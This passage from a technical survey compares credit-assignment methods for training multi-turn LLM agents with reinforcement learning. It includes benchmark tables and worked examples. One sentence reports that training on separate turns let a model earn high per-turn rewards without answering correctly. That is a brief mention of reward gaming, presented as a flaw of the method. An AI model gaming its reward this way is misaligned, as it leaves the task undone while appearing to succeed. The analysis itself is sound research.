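| 1.5B | ECPO | 92.7% ± 0.7 | 71.9% ± 1.7 |
| 7B | GiGPO | 90.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 2.6 |
| 7B | ECPO | 91.9% | 74.7% ± 3.0 |

On ALFWorld with the smaller model, the calibrated averages alone gave 89.8% and the weighting alone 89.6%. The gain probably comes from ECPO giving every turn that took action A the same credit. A good choice at this state no longer gets −2.65 because of a mistake five turns later in the same rollout. The ablation does not separate this averaging from the pull toward the mean, or test the turn-7 cutoff. Several of the reported standard deviations for individual ALFWorld tasks are exactly zero, which would be surprising for three separately trained models. This suggests that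 here, too, the seeds may vary only the testing.

More rollouts per task helped considerably more than calibration did.

| Rollouts per task | GiGPO | ECPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.9% | 76.6% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 92.7% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 94.5% |

Going from four rollouts to eight raised GiGPO's success rate by 15.6 points, but it also doubled the amount of experience. LSTAE instead fills small groups by keeping rollouts from earlier iterations, but this means some returns come from an older policy.

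### Tool outputs that almost match

ALFWorld and WebShop produce the same text every time the agent looks at the same thing, but many tools do not. For example, a text-recognition model may read a station name slightly differently from one call to the next, so exact hashing fails to match the two outputs. Feng and colleagues suggested approximate matching for such cases.

Li, Lu and colleagues (June 2026) tried it in *Perceive, Interact, Reason* with a vision-language agent that answers questions about maps and images. The agent has up to ten turns to use 18 tools, which read text, find objects, crop the image or draw a path on it. Their method, Observation-Relaxed GiGPO (OR-GIGPO), groups two turns if their tool outputs are identical or score at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with four rollouts per question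 and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | Rollouts with any step-level credit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 51.7% |
| GiGPO, exact match | 9.3% | 51.3% |
| OR-GIGPO, similarity 0.9 | 62.3% | 54.1% |
| OR-GIGPO, similarity 0.5 | 68.5% | 48.9% |

With exact matching, over 90% of rollouts got no step-level credit, and accuracy was about the same as with GRPO. Relaxing the match gave most rollouts step-level credit and raised accuracy 2.4 points above GRPO's. Relaxing it further added few rollouts and lowered accuracy below GRPO's, so a bad match appears to be worse than none. Each result is a single figure without an error estimate, so the 2.4-point gain could partly be chance.

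OR-GIGPO also groups turns by the tool output that the action produced, whereas GiGPO groups them by the state before the action. OR-GIGPO's baseline therefore depends on the action being evaluated, but the proof of unbiasedness requires a baseline that does not. Suppose cropping the image leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and highlighting a region 40% of the time, and each action always returns its own fixed output. OR-GIGPO then compares crops only with other crops and highlights only with other highlights. Both actions get an average step-level credit of zero, so only the rollout-level advantage can lead the agent to prefer cropping. The step-level credit that individual turns still receive comes from differences in how well rollouts went after the same tool output, and that credit belongs to other turns.

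All four rollouts start from the same question and image, so if the exact-match version had grouped turns by the state before the action, the first turns would always have matched, and most rollouts in groups with mixed results would have received some step-level credit. The 9.3% therefore probably measures how often tool outputs repeat, and is weak evidence of how often the agent is in the same situation.

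### Open-ended search and coding

Feng and colleagues point out that GiGPO reduces to GRPO when no state recurs, because $A^S$ is then zero. In practice, the starting state always recurs, because every rollout in the group begins there. The first turn gets roughly double credit even if the rollouts share no later state. In a question-answering task with at most four turns, the first turn is a sizable part of the rollout.

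Li, Zhou and colleagues tested such a task. A 3-billion-parameter model could search up to three times before answering, with five rollouts per question. GiGPO answered an average of 36.8% of questions correctly across seven question sets, and ECPO 37.5%. (The paper gives averages of 42.5% and 43.4%, which do not match its scores for the seven sets.) ECPO's gain was 0.7 points, compared with about 5 to 7 points for a model half that size on ALFWorld and WebShop. They attribute the smaller gain to the shorter rollouts and the scarcity of repeated states, but did not report how often states recurred. If they kept the turn-7 cutoff for this task, it would have switched off all of ECPO's step-level credit.

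The measured recurrence rates come from two simulators with fixed text and one set of visual tools. None of these four papers trains a coding agent or an agent that searches the live web. The objection that states rarely overlap in such open-ended tasks also motivates iStar, a method covered in the section on a model's own probabilities.

For coding agents, whether recurring states can serve as new starting points probably depends on what the trainer compares to decide that two states are the same. Observations should repeat fairly often, since many rollouts will begin by listing the same files or running the same tests. After the first edit, however, quite different code can produce the same test output. Comparing the contents of the repository would avoid this problem but yield few matches after that point, because two agents rarely write exactly the same patch.

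Matching the full history is even stricter. Two rollouts share a history only until their first difference, and a single rollout never has the same history twice. If the history includes the model's written reasoning, which varies from sample to sample, the first difference usually comes in the first turn. After that point, a trainer must deliberately create a shared state to get two actions from the same history.

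## Can values be passed between recurring states without a critic?

GiGPO compares actions taken at the same anchor state, but it scores each action by what happened later in its own rollout. A good search followed by a bad purchase therefore gets a low score. Several papers from 2026 use the other rollouts to correct this. If another rollout reached the page that the search led to and went on to succeed, that is evidence that the search was good.

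The trainer treats each recurring state as a node in a graph and each action as an edge from one node to the next. It estimates every node's value from outcomes in the batch and credits an action with the change in value it brings, $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. This is the residual $\delta_t$ from GAE, computed without a trained critic.

Many turns should receive different credit than their rollout's outcome implies. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* that early in ALFWorld training, about 22% of the turns in failed rollouts made progress toward the goal, while about 65% of the turns in successful rollouts did not.

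### A graph worked by hand

Take three rollouts of the shopping task, with a final reward of 0 or 1 and no discount:

- Rollout 1 searches for shoes, reaches a results page that lists the right pair, and buys it.
- Rollout 2 makes the same search, reaches the same page, and buys the wrong pair.
- Rollout 3 searches for handbags and gives up.

One in three rollouts from the start state succeeded, so the start state has a value of 1/3. The shoe results page has a value of 1/2, and the handbag page has a value of 0.

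| Turn | GRPO (no standard deviation) | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout 1, search | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Rollout 1, purchase | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| Rollout 2, search | −0.33 | +0.17 |
| Rollout 2, purchase | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Rollout 3, search | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Rollout 3, giving up | −0.33 | 0 |

Rollout 2 failed, but its search gets positive credit because rollout 1 succeeded from the page that search led to. The graph only changes which turns receive the credit. The credits in each rollout still add up to its GRPO advantage (for rollout 2, 0.17 − 0.50 = −0.33), because the values of the intermediate states cancel.

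Passing values between recurring states without a critic can assign credit only where rollouts meet or diverge. Along a stretch of states that only one rollout visited, each state's value is that rollout's return, so the value stays the same from state to state and the actions there get no credit.

Rollout 4 searches for handbags, notices the mistake, searches for shoes, reaches the same results page and buys the right pair. This raises the value of the results page to 2/3 and that of the start to 1/2. The handbag page can be valued in two ways. One of its two visits ended in success, so its average return is 1/2. But the successful visit went through the results page, where one rollout in three fails. Replacing that visit's return with the results page's value gives $\tfrac12\times\tfrac23=\tfrac13$. The methods below differ mainly in which kind of value they use.

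### Averaging the returns: G2PO and GAGPO

In Group-Graph Policy Optimization (G2PO), published in June 2026, a node's value is the average discounted return of all visits to it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, combine three advantages:

$$A=A^{EP}+w\,(A^{NC}+A^{EC}).$$

$A^{EP}$ is GRPO's rollout-level advantage. $A^{NC}$ compares the value of the node an action led to with the values of the nodes that other actions from the same starting node led to. $A^{EC}$ is the change in value, standardized over all transitions in the task's graph. It is included because standardizing at each node separately gives a trivial choice the same ±1 as a decisive one. In the paper's WebShop tests, $w=0.8$ worked best.

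GAGPO (May 2026) uses the same averages. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GAGPO*, write $\bar V(s)$ for the average return of all visits to $s$ and apply GAE to it:

$$\delta_t^{(i)}=r_t^{(i)}+\gamma\bar V\big(s_{t+1}^{(i)}\big)-\bar V\big(s_t^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat A_t^{(i)}=\delta_t^{(i)}+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}^{(i)},$$

with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.8$. They standardize the result over all turns of the task's rollouts and leave out the rollout-level advantage.

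At $\lambda=0.8$, most of the blame for a later mistake still reaches earlier turns. In the four-rollout graph without a discount, rollout 2's search has a residual of +0.17 and its purchase −0.67, so the search gets $0.17-0.8\times0.67=-0.37$, compared with −0.5 from GiGPO's step-level credit. The search would get positive credit only if $\lambda$ were below 1/4. Yet $\lambda=0$ did much worse in training, with 85.8% success on ALFWorld instead of 93.5%, probably because the many turns between meeting points then get almost no signal.

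How much GAE itself contributes is unclear. At $\lambda=1$, the formula reduces to the observed return minus the node's average. Zhu and colleagues report 91.7% for that setting in one table. In another, they report 87.1% for a "Monte Carlo" version, which should be nearly the same unless it scales the advantages differently. The gain from $\lambda=0.8$ is therefore between 1.8 and 6.4 points.

Removing the discount lowered success more, to 82.7%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from passing credit over long distances. But $\gamma\lambda$, which controls that distance, rose only from 0.76 to 0.80, and the $\lambda=1$ run did well with $\gamma\lambda$ at 0.95. The discount more likely helps because it makes wasted turns reduce the return.

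Under GAGPO's formula, if only the starting state recurs, every residual after the first turn is zero, so GAGPO trains only the first turn. G2PO would still have its rollout-level advantage. This result differs from the GAGPO paper's prediction that the method approaches an ordinary per-rollout estimate when states stop recurring.

### Measuring the shortest route: GraphGPO

GraphGPO, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a distance instead of an average. For each node, the trainer finds the smallest number of turns $d(s)$ that leads to success along recorded edges, even if the route combines parts of several rollouts. An action that leads to $s'$ scores

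$$r_{\text{succ}}\,\omega^{\,d(s')+1},\qquad 0<\omega<1.$$

If no recorded route leads from $s'$ to success, the trainer sets its distance to the largest finite distance in the graph plus one. It then standardizes the scores of the actions at each node and adds GRPO's rollout-level advantage with equal weight.

In the four-rollout graph, the shoe results page is one turn from success and the handbag page is two turns away. Rollout 2's search therefore gets +1 after standardization. The rollout-level advantage is −1, so the total is zero, and training no longer discourages the good search but doesn't encourage it either.

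The distance ignores how often a route worked. A page where one rollout in eight reached the goal in one turn ranks above a page where seven in eight reached it in two turns. This ranking makes some sense in a deterministic environment, where a recorded route works every time and the agent could learn to take it. In a random environment, one lucky success can make a bad page look close to the goal.

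Cheng and colleagues also prove that their score has zero variance in a deterministic environment, given the state and action. But the proof treats the graph as fixed, and the noise arises because a new batch of rollouts would produce a different graph with different distances.

Sokoban suits this method because its moves are deterministic. A vision-language model trained with GraphGPO solved 87.0% of Sokoban boards, 10 percentage points more than the same model trained with GiGPO.

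### Solving for all values at once

The Bellman equation requires each state's value to equal the average discounted value of the states that follow it. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, solve this equation exactly for the graph of each task. Let $M(s,s')$ be the fraction of visits to $s$ that led next to $s'$, and let $b(s)$ be the discount $\beta$ times the fraction that led directly to success. The values satisfy

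$$V=\beta MV+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad (I-\beta M)\,V=b.$$

This is one system of linear equations, with a unique solution for any $\beta$ below 1. The paper, from September 2026, uses $\beta=0.98$. An action's credit is $Q-V$, where $Q$ is $\beta$ times the average value of the states it led to. The trainer divides the credit by the standard deviation across the node's actions, multiplies it by five, and then adds GRPO's advantage.

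Ignoring the small discount, the equation gives the handbag page a value of 1/3 in the four-rollout graph. Rollout 2's search gets +0.17, which becomes +1 after standardization and +4 in total.

The closure also corrects the distortion from loops described earlier. Suppose one rollout buys the right shoes on its first visit to a page, and another leaves the page and returns seven times before giving up. The average over all nine visits is 0.11. Seven of those visits only lead back to the same page, and the other two end in one success and one failure, so the Bellman equation gives 0.5 without a discount. With $\beta=0.98$, it gives 0.43.

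Ren and colleagues started from average returns and applied the equation a limited number of times to test how much passing values between states helps.

| Rounds of passing values | ALFWorld success, 1.5B model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.0% |
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 93.8% |
| Until nothing changes | 96.1% |

GiGPO reached 89.3% in the same software, 6.8 points below the closure. Passing values accounts for 3.1 of those points, so the rest must come from other changes, such as averaging over all uses of an action and giving step-level credit more weight. The success rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each evaluation used 128 test episodes. If so, the 3.1 points amount to four episodes.

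They also prove that shifting probability toward actions with positive credit cannot lower the success rate. The proof applies to the process recorded in the graph, where an action leads only to states seen in the batch, so it does not guarantee improvement in the real environment.

Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) published a closely related method, GRAFT, in *Back to the Definition* the same month. GRAFT reaches the solution by repeated updates, credits each action with the change in value, and then applies a version of GAE to the graph. They prove that this credit has no more error than GRPO's or GiGPO's in a deterministic environment, but the proof uses the true value of every state, and with eight rollouts the trainer has only rough estimates of those values.

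### Sharing part of a continuation

In the methods above, every visit to a node has the same value. ConCal (October 2026) keeps a separate value for each visit and moves it only part of the way toward the shared average. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also match more strictly. Two visits share evidence only if the previous state, the previous action and the current state all agree. For a visit whose reward and next value add up to $Y=r+\gamma\hat V_{\text{next}}$,

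$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n+1}\,Y+\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar Y,$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average over matching visits and $n$ is the number of rollouts they come from. The trainer repeats this update so that shared evidence travels back to earlier turns. It then compares the resulting action values within each state, as GiGPO does with returns.

In the four-rollout graph, rollouts 1 and 2 share evidence at the results page, but rollout 4 is excluded because it came from the handbag page. The page's value for rollout 2 is $\tfrac13\times0+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=\tfrac13$, so rollout 2's search receives a credit of $\tfrac13-\tfrac12\approx-0.17$. This is still negative, but a third of the −0.5 that GiGPO assigns.

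In a WebShop example from the paper, GiGPO and ConCal rank two actions in opposite order. The task requires an item in the color Zest and the size 5X, and the agent has chosen only the color. In one rollout it selects the size and later fails. In another it clicks Zest again and later succeeds. From these two returns, GiGPO rates the useless click 6.98 points above the size selection. ConCal, which uses evidence from matching visits, rates the size selection 0.65 points higher.

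Chen and colleagues also tested whether the estimates had become more accurate, which is more direct than measuring the final success rate. On the same recorded rollouts, they compared the estimated differences between actions with held-out returns. ConCal reduced the squared error by 34.3% on ALFWorld and 16.8% on WebShop. Most of this reduction came from shrinking the differences, since scaling down GiGPO's estimates without changing their order reduced the error nearly as much. ConCal ranked two actions in the same order as the held-out returns 61.2% of the time on ALFWorld, up from 58.8%, and 81.8% on WebShop, up from 74.5%.

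In training, the repeated update added little. Sharing evidence only once gave 93.5% on ALFWorld and 78.7% on WebShop, compared with 94.3% and 79.7% for the full method. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were 2 to 3 points.

### How large are the gains?

All five methods have results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight rollouts per task. Each row below gives success rates from a single paper, including its GRPO and GiGPO baselines. The times show how long the additional credit calculation takes in one training step.

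| Method | ALFWorld: GRPO / GiGPO / method | WebShop: GRPO / GiGPO / method | Seeds | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2PO | 72.8 / 86.7 / 95.0% | 56.8 / 67.4 / 71.2% | 3 | about 1 s |
| GAGPO | 70.3 / 88.1 / 93.5% | 66.4 / 62.5 / 78.1% | 3 | not reported |
| GraphGPO | 77.9 / 90.9 / 92.7% | 71.4 / 73.8 / 78.7% | 3, testing only | 0.13 s |
| Bellman closure | 77.7 / 89.3 / 96.1% | 71.1 / 75.8 / 81.5% | 3 | 0.06 s |
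| ConCal | 77.9 / 90.9 / 94.3% | 71.4 / 73.8 / 79.7% | 3 | 0.04 s |

Results from different rows are not directly comparable. GRPO's success rate on WebShop ranges from 56.8% to 71.4%, a spread nearly as large as the biggest gain over GiGPO in the table. When Ren and colleagues ran both GraphGPO and the closure on Sokoban, GraphGPO solved 77.6% of boards and the closure solved 82.8%, but GraphGPO's result in another paper was 87.0%.

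Even the comparisons within a row have weaknesses. G2PO's baselines are identical to results Feng and colleagues published in 2025, so some of its gain may come from newer software. ConCal's baselines in the table come from the GraphGPO paper, but Chen and colleagues also ran GiGPO's estimator in their own software and got almost the same numbers (90.9% and 73.4%). GAGPO also computes PPO's probability ratio once per action instead of once per token. Without this change, its results were 89.6% and 73.5%, so most of its gain on ALFWorld may not come from the graph.

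Every method still beat GiGPO on both benchmarks, by 2 to 8 points on ALFWorld and 4 to 16 on WebShop. The gains were generally smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model. G2PO reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 78.3% on WebShop, 6.1 and 3.1 points above GiGPO. GAGPO beat GiGPO by 6.8 and 4.2 points, and GraphGPO by only 1.0 and 1.9. The closure reached 96.9% and 81.5%. ConCal has no results at this size.

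With the smaller model, some of these gains are no larger than those plain GiGPO got from a longer memory in the study by He and colleagues.

The G2PO paper reports the only test on a less repetitive task, AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing Python code. With a 14-billion-parameter model, G2PO completed 27.6% of tasks, GiGPO 25.7% and GRPO 24.8%. The paper gives no error estimates, and G2PO's lead over GiGPO is small enough that it could be due to chance.

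### When two states only look the same

These methods all join the start of one rollout to the end of another. This is valid only if the matched state contains everything that affects what happens next. ALFWorld's countertop text, described earlier, doesn't meet this condition because it omits what the agent is carrying.

Suppose the task is to put a hot egg on the countertop. Half of the rollouts fetch and heat the egg (counted here as one turn), carry it to the countertop and put it down. The other half go straight to the countertop empty-handed and fail. If the trainer matches states by their text, it merges the arrivals at the countertop from both kinds of rollout into one node with a value of 0.5.

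| Turn | True advantage | Credit with average returns | Credit with Bellman values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch and heat the egg | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Carry it to the countertop | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Put it down | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Go straight to the countertop | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Act there with empty hands | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With average returns, the error affects only actions that lead to or from the false match. Bellman values spread it to earlier actions, so even fetching the egg gets no credit. GiGPO's step-level method assigns the correct credit to the first turn because it uses each rollout's own return.

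Here the mixed value replaces the action's own outcome as well as supplying the baseline, so the expected gradient is wrong and more rollouts would not fix it. In GiGPO, a mixed group supplies only the baseline, so different histories add noise without changing the expected gradient.

The published settings can make the error worse. GraphGPO finds a two-turn route through the countertop and a three-turn route through the egg, so it gives the useless shortcut an advantage of +1 and fetching the egg −1. The rollout-level advantages of −1 and +1 cancel these exactly, so the agent learns nothing from the first turn. In the closure, the discount makes the shortcut look better by only 0.01, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. These are multiplied by the weight of five and added to the rollout-level advantages, so the shortcut ends up with +4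 unless the method's minimum divisor is large enough to prevent it.

The papers differ in how they decide whether two states match. Cheng and colleagues add the agent's location, the items it holds and the objects it has moved to the ALFWorld prompt. If the matching key includes the held items, the two countertop visits no longer match. Ren and colleagues rely on an "environment-aware" matching rule that someone has to design for each environment. Wang and colleagues require an exact match on the text of the current observation. On AppWorld, this text is the output or error message of a Python call, and the same error can appear even when the apps hold different data.

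Zhu and colleagues list partial observability as a limitation because they expect it to make exact matches rare. The egg example shows that hidden information can also create matches that should not exist.

ConCal would separate the two countertop visits because the agents came from different places. It would miss an earlier difference if, for example, both agents had stopped at the same drawer on the way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that differences in history, hidden state or remaining turns can bias the shared values. For example, WebShop ends an episode after 15 turns. An agent that reaches the right results page at turn 14 has too few turns left to open a product, choose a size and buy it, but successes from earlier visits still make reaching that page look valuable.

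A stricter key would catch more of these differences, but it also leaves fewer true matches, as with HGPO's history groups.

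## Can the environment be rewound to create a shared state?

Matching states across completed rollouts works only if the rollouts happen to reach the same state and the matching key captures everything that matters. A trainer that controls the environment can instead create a shared state by saving the environment at a chosen turn, having the agent continue from there several times, and comparing the results. All continuations start from the same environment state and history, so false matches such as the one at the ALFWorld countertop cannot occur.

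### Resuming a text

When a model only writes text, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and feeding that text back into the model restores it exactly. VinePPO, which Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in October 2024, uses this to replace the critic on math problems. At each step of a solution, the trainer samples $K$ new continuations and averages their rewards $R_k$. The advantage of a step is the change in this average:

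$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k,\qquad \hat A_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

The continuations from $s_t$ are independent of the step actually taken there, so $\hat A_t$ equals the true advantage on average. On math problems, VinePPO did better than PPO with a trained critic.

Each estimate is noisy. If half of all continuations succeed, the mean of four has a standard error of 0.25, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of 0.35. Reducing the error in the difference to 0.1 would take 50 continuations from each state. Training can work with far fewer because these errors average out over many updates.

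### What an agent's trainer has to restore

Returning an agent to an earlier state requires restoring its environment as well as its text history. Suppose a trainer runs two continuations from the same point in a coding task and restores only the text before the second. If the first continuation changed files, the second will work on files that no longer match what the agent has read. A complete snapshot may need to include files, running processes, database contents, open pages and logins, and the memory of any simulated user. Each continuation also needs its own copy, so that its actions cannot affect the others.

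If the environment is deterministic, the trainer can instead restart it and replay the recorded actions up to the branch point. This takes time to run the tools, but the model doesn't have to generate any text.

How much the trainer must restore depends on the task. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses four benchmarks that illustrate the range. In ToolQA, the agent analyzes a table of coffee prices in Python, and every call gets a fresh copy of the table, so restoring the text is nearly enough. In WebShop, repeating the searches and clicks leads back to the same page. The two AgentBench tasks are harder to restore because the agent changes database tables in one and runs shell commands in a Linux container in the other. The trainer must copy the database or container, or rerun every command.

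### The cost of branching everywhere

Suppose a rollout has ten turns, and the trainer samples four fresh continuations from the state before each turn. These 40 continuations run for ten turns from the first state, nine from the second and so on, for a total of 220 turns, equivalent to 22 complete rollouts. Doing this for all eight rollouts in a group would add 1,760 turns to the original 80.

The computation required grows with the square of the number of turns. Branching into four at every turn of every branch requires far more, because the number of rollouts grows exponentially and reaches $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ after ten turns.

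Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, make this argument about their own method, multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO). It assumes that every turn earns a reward of its own, such as a score for whether a search found the answer. At each turn before the last, the trainer samples $G$ actions from the same state and standardizes their immediate rewards, which gives the intermediate advantage $A^I$. It standardizes the final rewards separately to get the outcome advantage $A^O$. With $T$ turns, the action at turn $t$ of rollout $i$ receives

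$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{l=t}^{T-1}\alpha^{\,l-t}A^I_{i,l}+\alpha^{\,T-t}A^O_i,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the credit from later turns. The last turn needs no new group, so the tree has $G^{T-1}$ rollouts. With four samples and ten turns that is still 262,144. MT-GRPO also requires every rollout in the group to have the same number of turns.

The exponential growth comes from continuing every branch. If the trainer scored four actions at each turn and continued only one of them, ten turns would need about 40 actions. But the discarded actions would get credit only for their immediate reward, and a search that earns a high immediate reward may not lead to a correct answer.

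### Two turns and no rewinding

The MT-GRPO experiment avoids rewinding the environment by using only two turns. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model searches Wikipedia once and then answers a trivia question. All rollouts share the starting state, so the trainer can compare their first turns directly.

Trained using GRPO with a reward only for the final answer, the model stopped calling the search tool and answered no validation questions correctly. Adding the search rewards to the final reward raised accuracy to 33.5%, and MT-GRPO reached 50.1%. This last difference is large but has two possible causes: MT-GRPO doesn't credit the answer for the quality of the preceding search, and it standardizes the two kinds of reward separately, which changes their relative weight. It still compares the final answer's reward with the group mean, although the rollouts contain different search results by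 then.

For rollouts of up to four turns, Wei and colleagues switched to PPO, which has a critic and therefore needs no group at each state. A 120-billion-parameter model judged each turn and supplied its reward. Accuracy averaged 44.7% over seven question sets, compared with 43.2% for PPO with only a final reward and 42.9% for PPO with a merged reward. The merged-reward result comes from an earlier paper, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of reward timing. The version with turn rewards also produced correctly formatted output 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% with only a final reward, so better formatting may explain some of the 1.5-point gain in accuracy.

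Training on each turn as a separate example with its own reward lowered accuracy to 29.3%. The model often received high turn rewards without answering correctly, which is the risk of judging actions by their immediate reward alone. But training on separate turns also lowered accuracy, to 33.5%, when only the final answer was rewarded, so the turn rewards cannot fully explain the drop.

### What sibling rollouts can be compared with

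Continuations from the same branch point (siblings) provide a good baseline for what happens after that point. In the earlier two-turn example, the trainer needed 24 visits to the bad state with the group baseline and 8 with the state's exact value as the baseline. If four rollouts continue from that state and the trainer compares each with the mean of the other three, it needs about 11 visits for the same precision.

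The siblings are not a valid baseline for actions before the branch point, because those actions influenced all the siblings' rewards. Uneven branching also changes how much each early action counts, for example when three first actions lead to states with different chances of success and the trainer branches only the second state.

| First action | Success rate afterwards | Rollouts | Average advantage per rollout | Total |
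|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| B | 80% | 4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| C | 10% | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The mean over the six rollouts is 0.7. Action B appears in four of them, so training pushes it up twice as hard as A, although A has the higher reward. Averaging B's four rewards into one before computing the group mean would fix this. The mean would then be 0.6, and the three actions would get advantages of +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5.

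### Branching where a scorer sees progress

Tree methods keep the cost down by branching at only a few states. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, call theirs PATR. It starts with four rollouts per task and pauses them at fixed intervals. At each pause, a separate scorer rates every unfinished rollout from 0 to 1 for how promising it looks. The trainer then

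- splits the two most promising rollouts into two continuations each;
- stops any rollout that scores more than 0.5 below the median or has repeated one action six times;
- lets the others continue.

On coding tasks, rollouts pause every 13 turns and can last up to 50, so their number can grow from four to six, eight and finally ten. If none ended early, this tree would contain 344 turns, compared with 400 for eight independent rollouts. The scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model on its own server, uses additional compute.

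Li and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They also trained two smaller models on FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole. ARPO, one of their comparison methods, branches where the model is uncertain about its next tokens. The table gives success rates.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | FrozenLake, 0.5B | FrozenLake, 3B |
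|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight independent rollouts | 22.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| DAPO, eight independent rollouts | 24.6% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| ARPO | 25.4% | 69.7% | 68.7% |
| Same tree, random branching | 24.8% | 56.3% | 72.7% |
| PATR | 27.2% | 75.8% | 74.3% |

PATR did best in every column. On SWE-bench, its 2.4-point lead over random branching is weak evidence for the scorer, because the limited number of issues alone gives each result a standard error of about 2 points. Pausing every 15 turns instead of 13 lowered PATR's result to 23.4%, while pausing every 20 gave 24.6%. This irregular pattern suggests much of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs. The reported settings are also the best of those tried on the same 500 issues.

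The FrozenLake gains are hard to attribute to branching, because most rollouts late in training probably ended before they could branch. The first pause comes at turn 5, but trained agents needed only about three or four turns on average.

PATR creates true shared states, but it compares each rollout with the mean of the whole tree rather than using those states as baselines. That mean has the weighting problem described above, and Li and colleagues acknowledge "a controlled and localized bias" from uneven sampling. They also stress that the scorer leaves the task reward unchanged. But a rollout stopped early usually counts as a failure even if it might have recovered, so the scorer affects some of the rewards used in training.

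### Learning where to branch

A fixed rule may keep branching at states where nothing useful can happen. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict which branches will help. Their method, Recoverability-Aware Intervention Learning (RAIL), starts with four rollouts and considers branching at turns where the model was uncertain. At each such turn, the network chooses whether to sample 4, 8 or 12 continuations and which of three levels of sampling randomness to use. If the predicted gain is too small for all nine combinations, the trainer does not branch.

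The network learns from how much earlier branches moved the group's mean reward toward 0.5, where rewards of 0 and 1 vary most:

$$y=\big|\bar R_{\text{before}}-0.5\big|-\big|\bar R_{\text{after}}-0.5\big|-\text{cost}.$$

If one of four rollouts succeeded and three of four new continuations also succeed, the group's mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.25 before subtracting the cost. This gain measures the mix of rewards in the group and is weak evidence of whether the choice at the branch point mattered. If all four original rollouts failed and all four continuations succeed, the gain is 0.5, the largest possible. But the continuations all receive the same reward, so comparing them cannot identify which next action was better.

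Early in training, the trainer tries increasing numbers of continuations to collect examples, and then the network takes over. On one benchmark, the network's predictions correlated at 0.31 with the gains from 1,487 branches, while the model's uncertainty correlated at only 0.01. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the trainer had apparently already selected the turns it branched from for high uncertainty.

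Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each method. Tree-GRPO, one of the baselines, builds trees of fixed shape and compares siblings after each branch.

| Method | Rollouts per task | AgentBench, Linux | AgentBench, database | WebShop | ToolQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16 | 27.3% | 56.3% | 37.2% | 81.9% |
| GRPO | 32 | 27.5% | 57.7% | 41.7% | 84.3% |
| Tree-GRPO | 16 | 28.6% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 83.3% |
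| ARPO | 24 to 30 | 29.6% | 60.3% | 40.7% | 84.3% |
| RAIL | 11 to 13 | 33.3% | 61.7% | 45.9% | 86.8% |

RAIL beat GRPO with fewer than half as many rollouts as GRPO's 32. The reported standard deviations are mostly under one point, and several are exactly zero, so they probably come from testing one trained model repeatedly. Results also depend on the options available. Success on the Linux tasks fell to 29.3% with four options instead of nine.

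Tree-GRPO is the only method in the table that uses siblings as a baseline, and it gained just 0.3 to 1.4 points over GRPO with the same number of rollouts. RAIL gained more while comparing every rollout with the whole group. In these experiments, the choice of which rollouts to collect apparently mattered more than having a baseline for the shared state.

RAIL's update is a biased estimate of the policy gradient, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. RAIL samples some continuations with the temperature, which controls randomness, set as high as 2.5, but trains on them as if the ordinary policy had produced them. If the policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 0.71 and 0.29. Adding an equal bonus to both actions would then push the policy toward the rarer one instead of canceling out, so even a constant baseline can change the expected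 update.

PATR and RAIL need to resume a partly finished task, but neither paper explains how the software restores the environment. For a coding agent, restoring it must involve either copying the container or rerunning the agent's commands.

### Rewinding to the decisive mistake

*PIVOT* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured what rewinding achieves at the pivot step, the first action after which the agent can no longer finish the task in the turns it has left. In Sokoban, this could be the push that traps a box in a corner.

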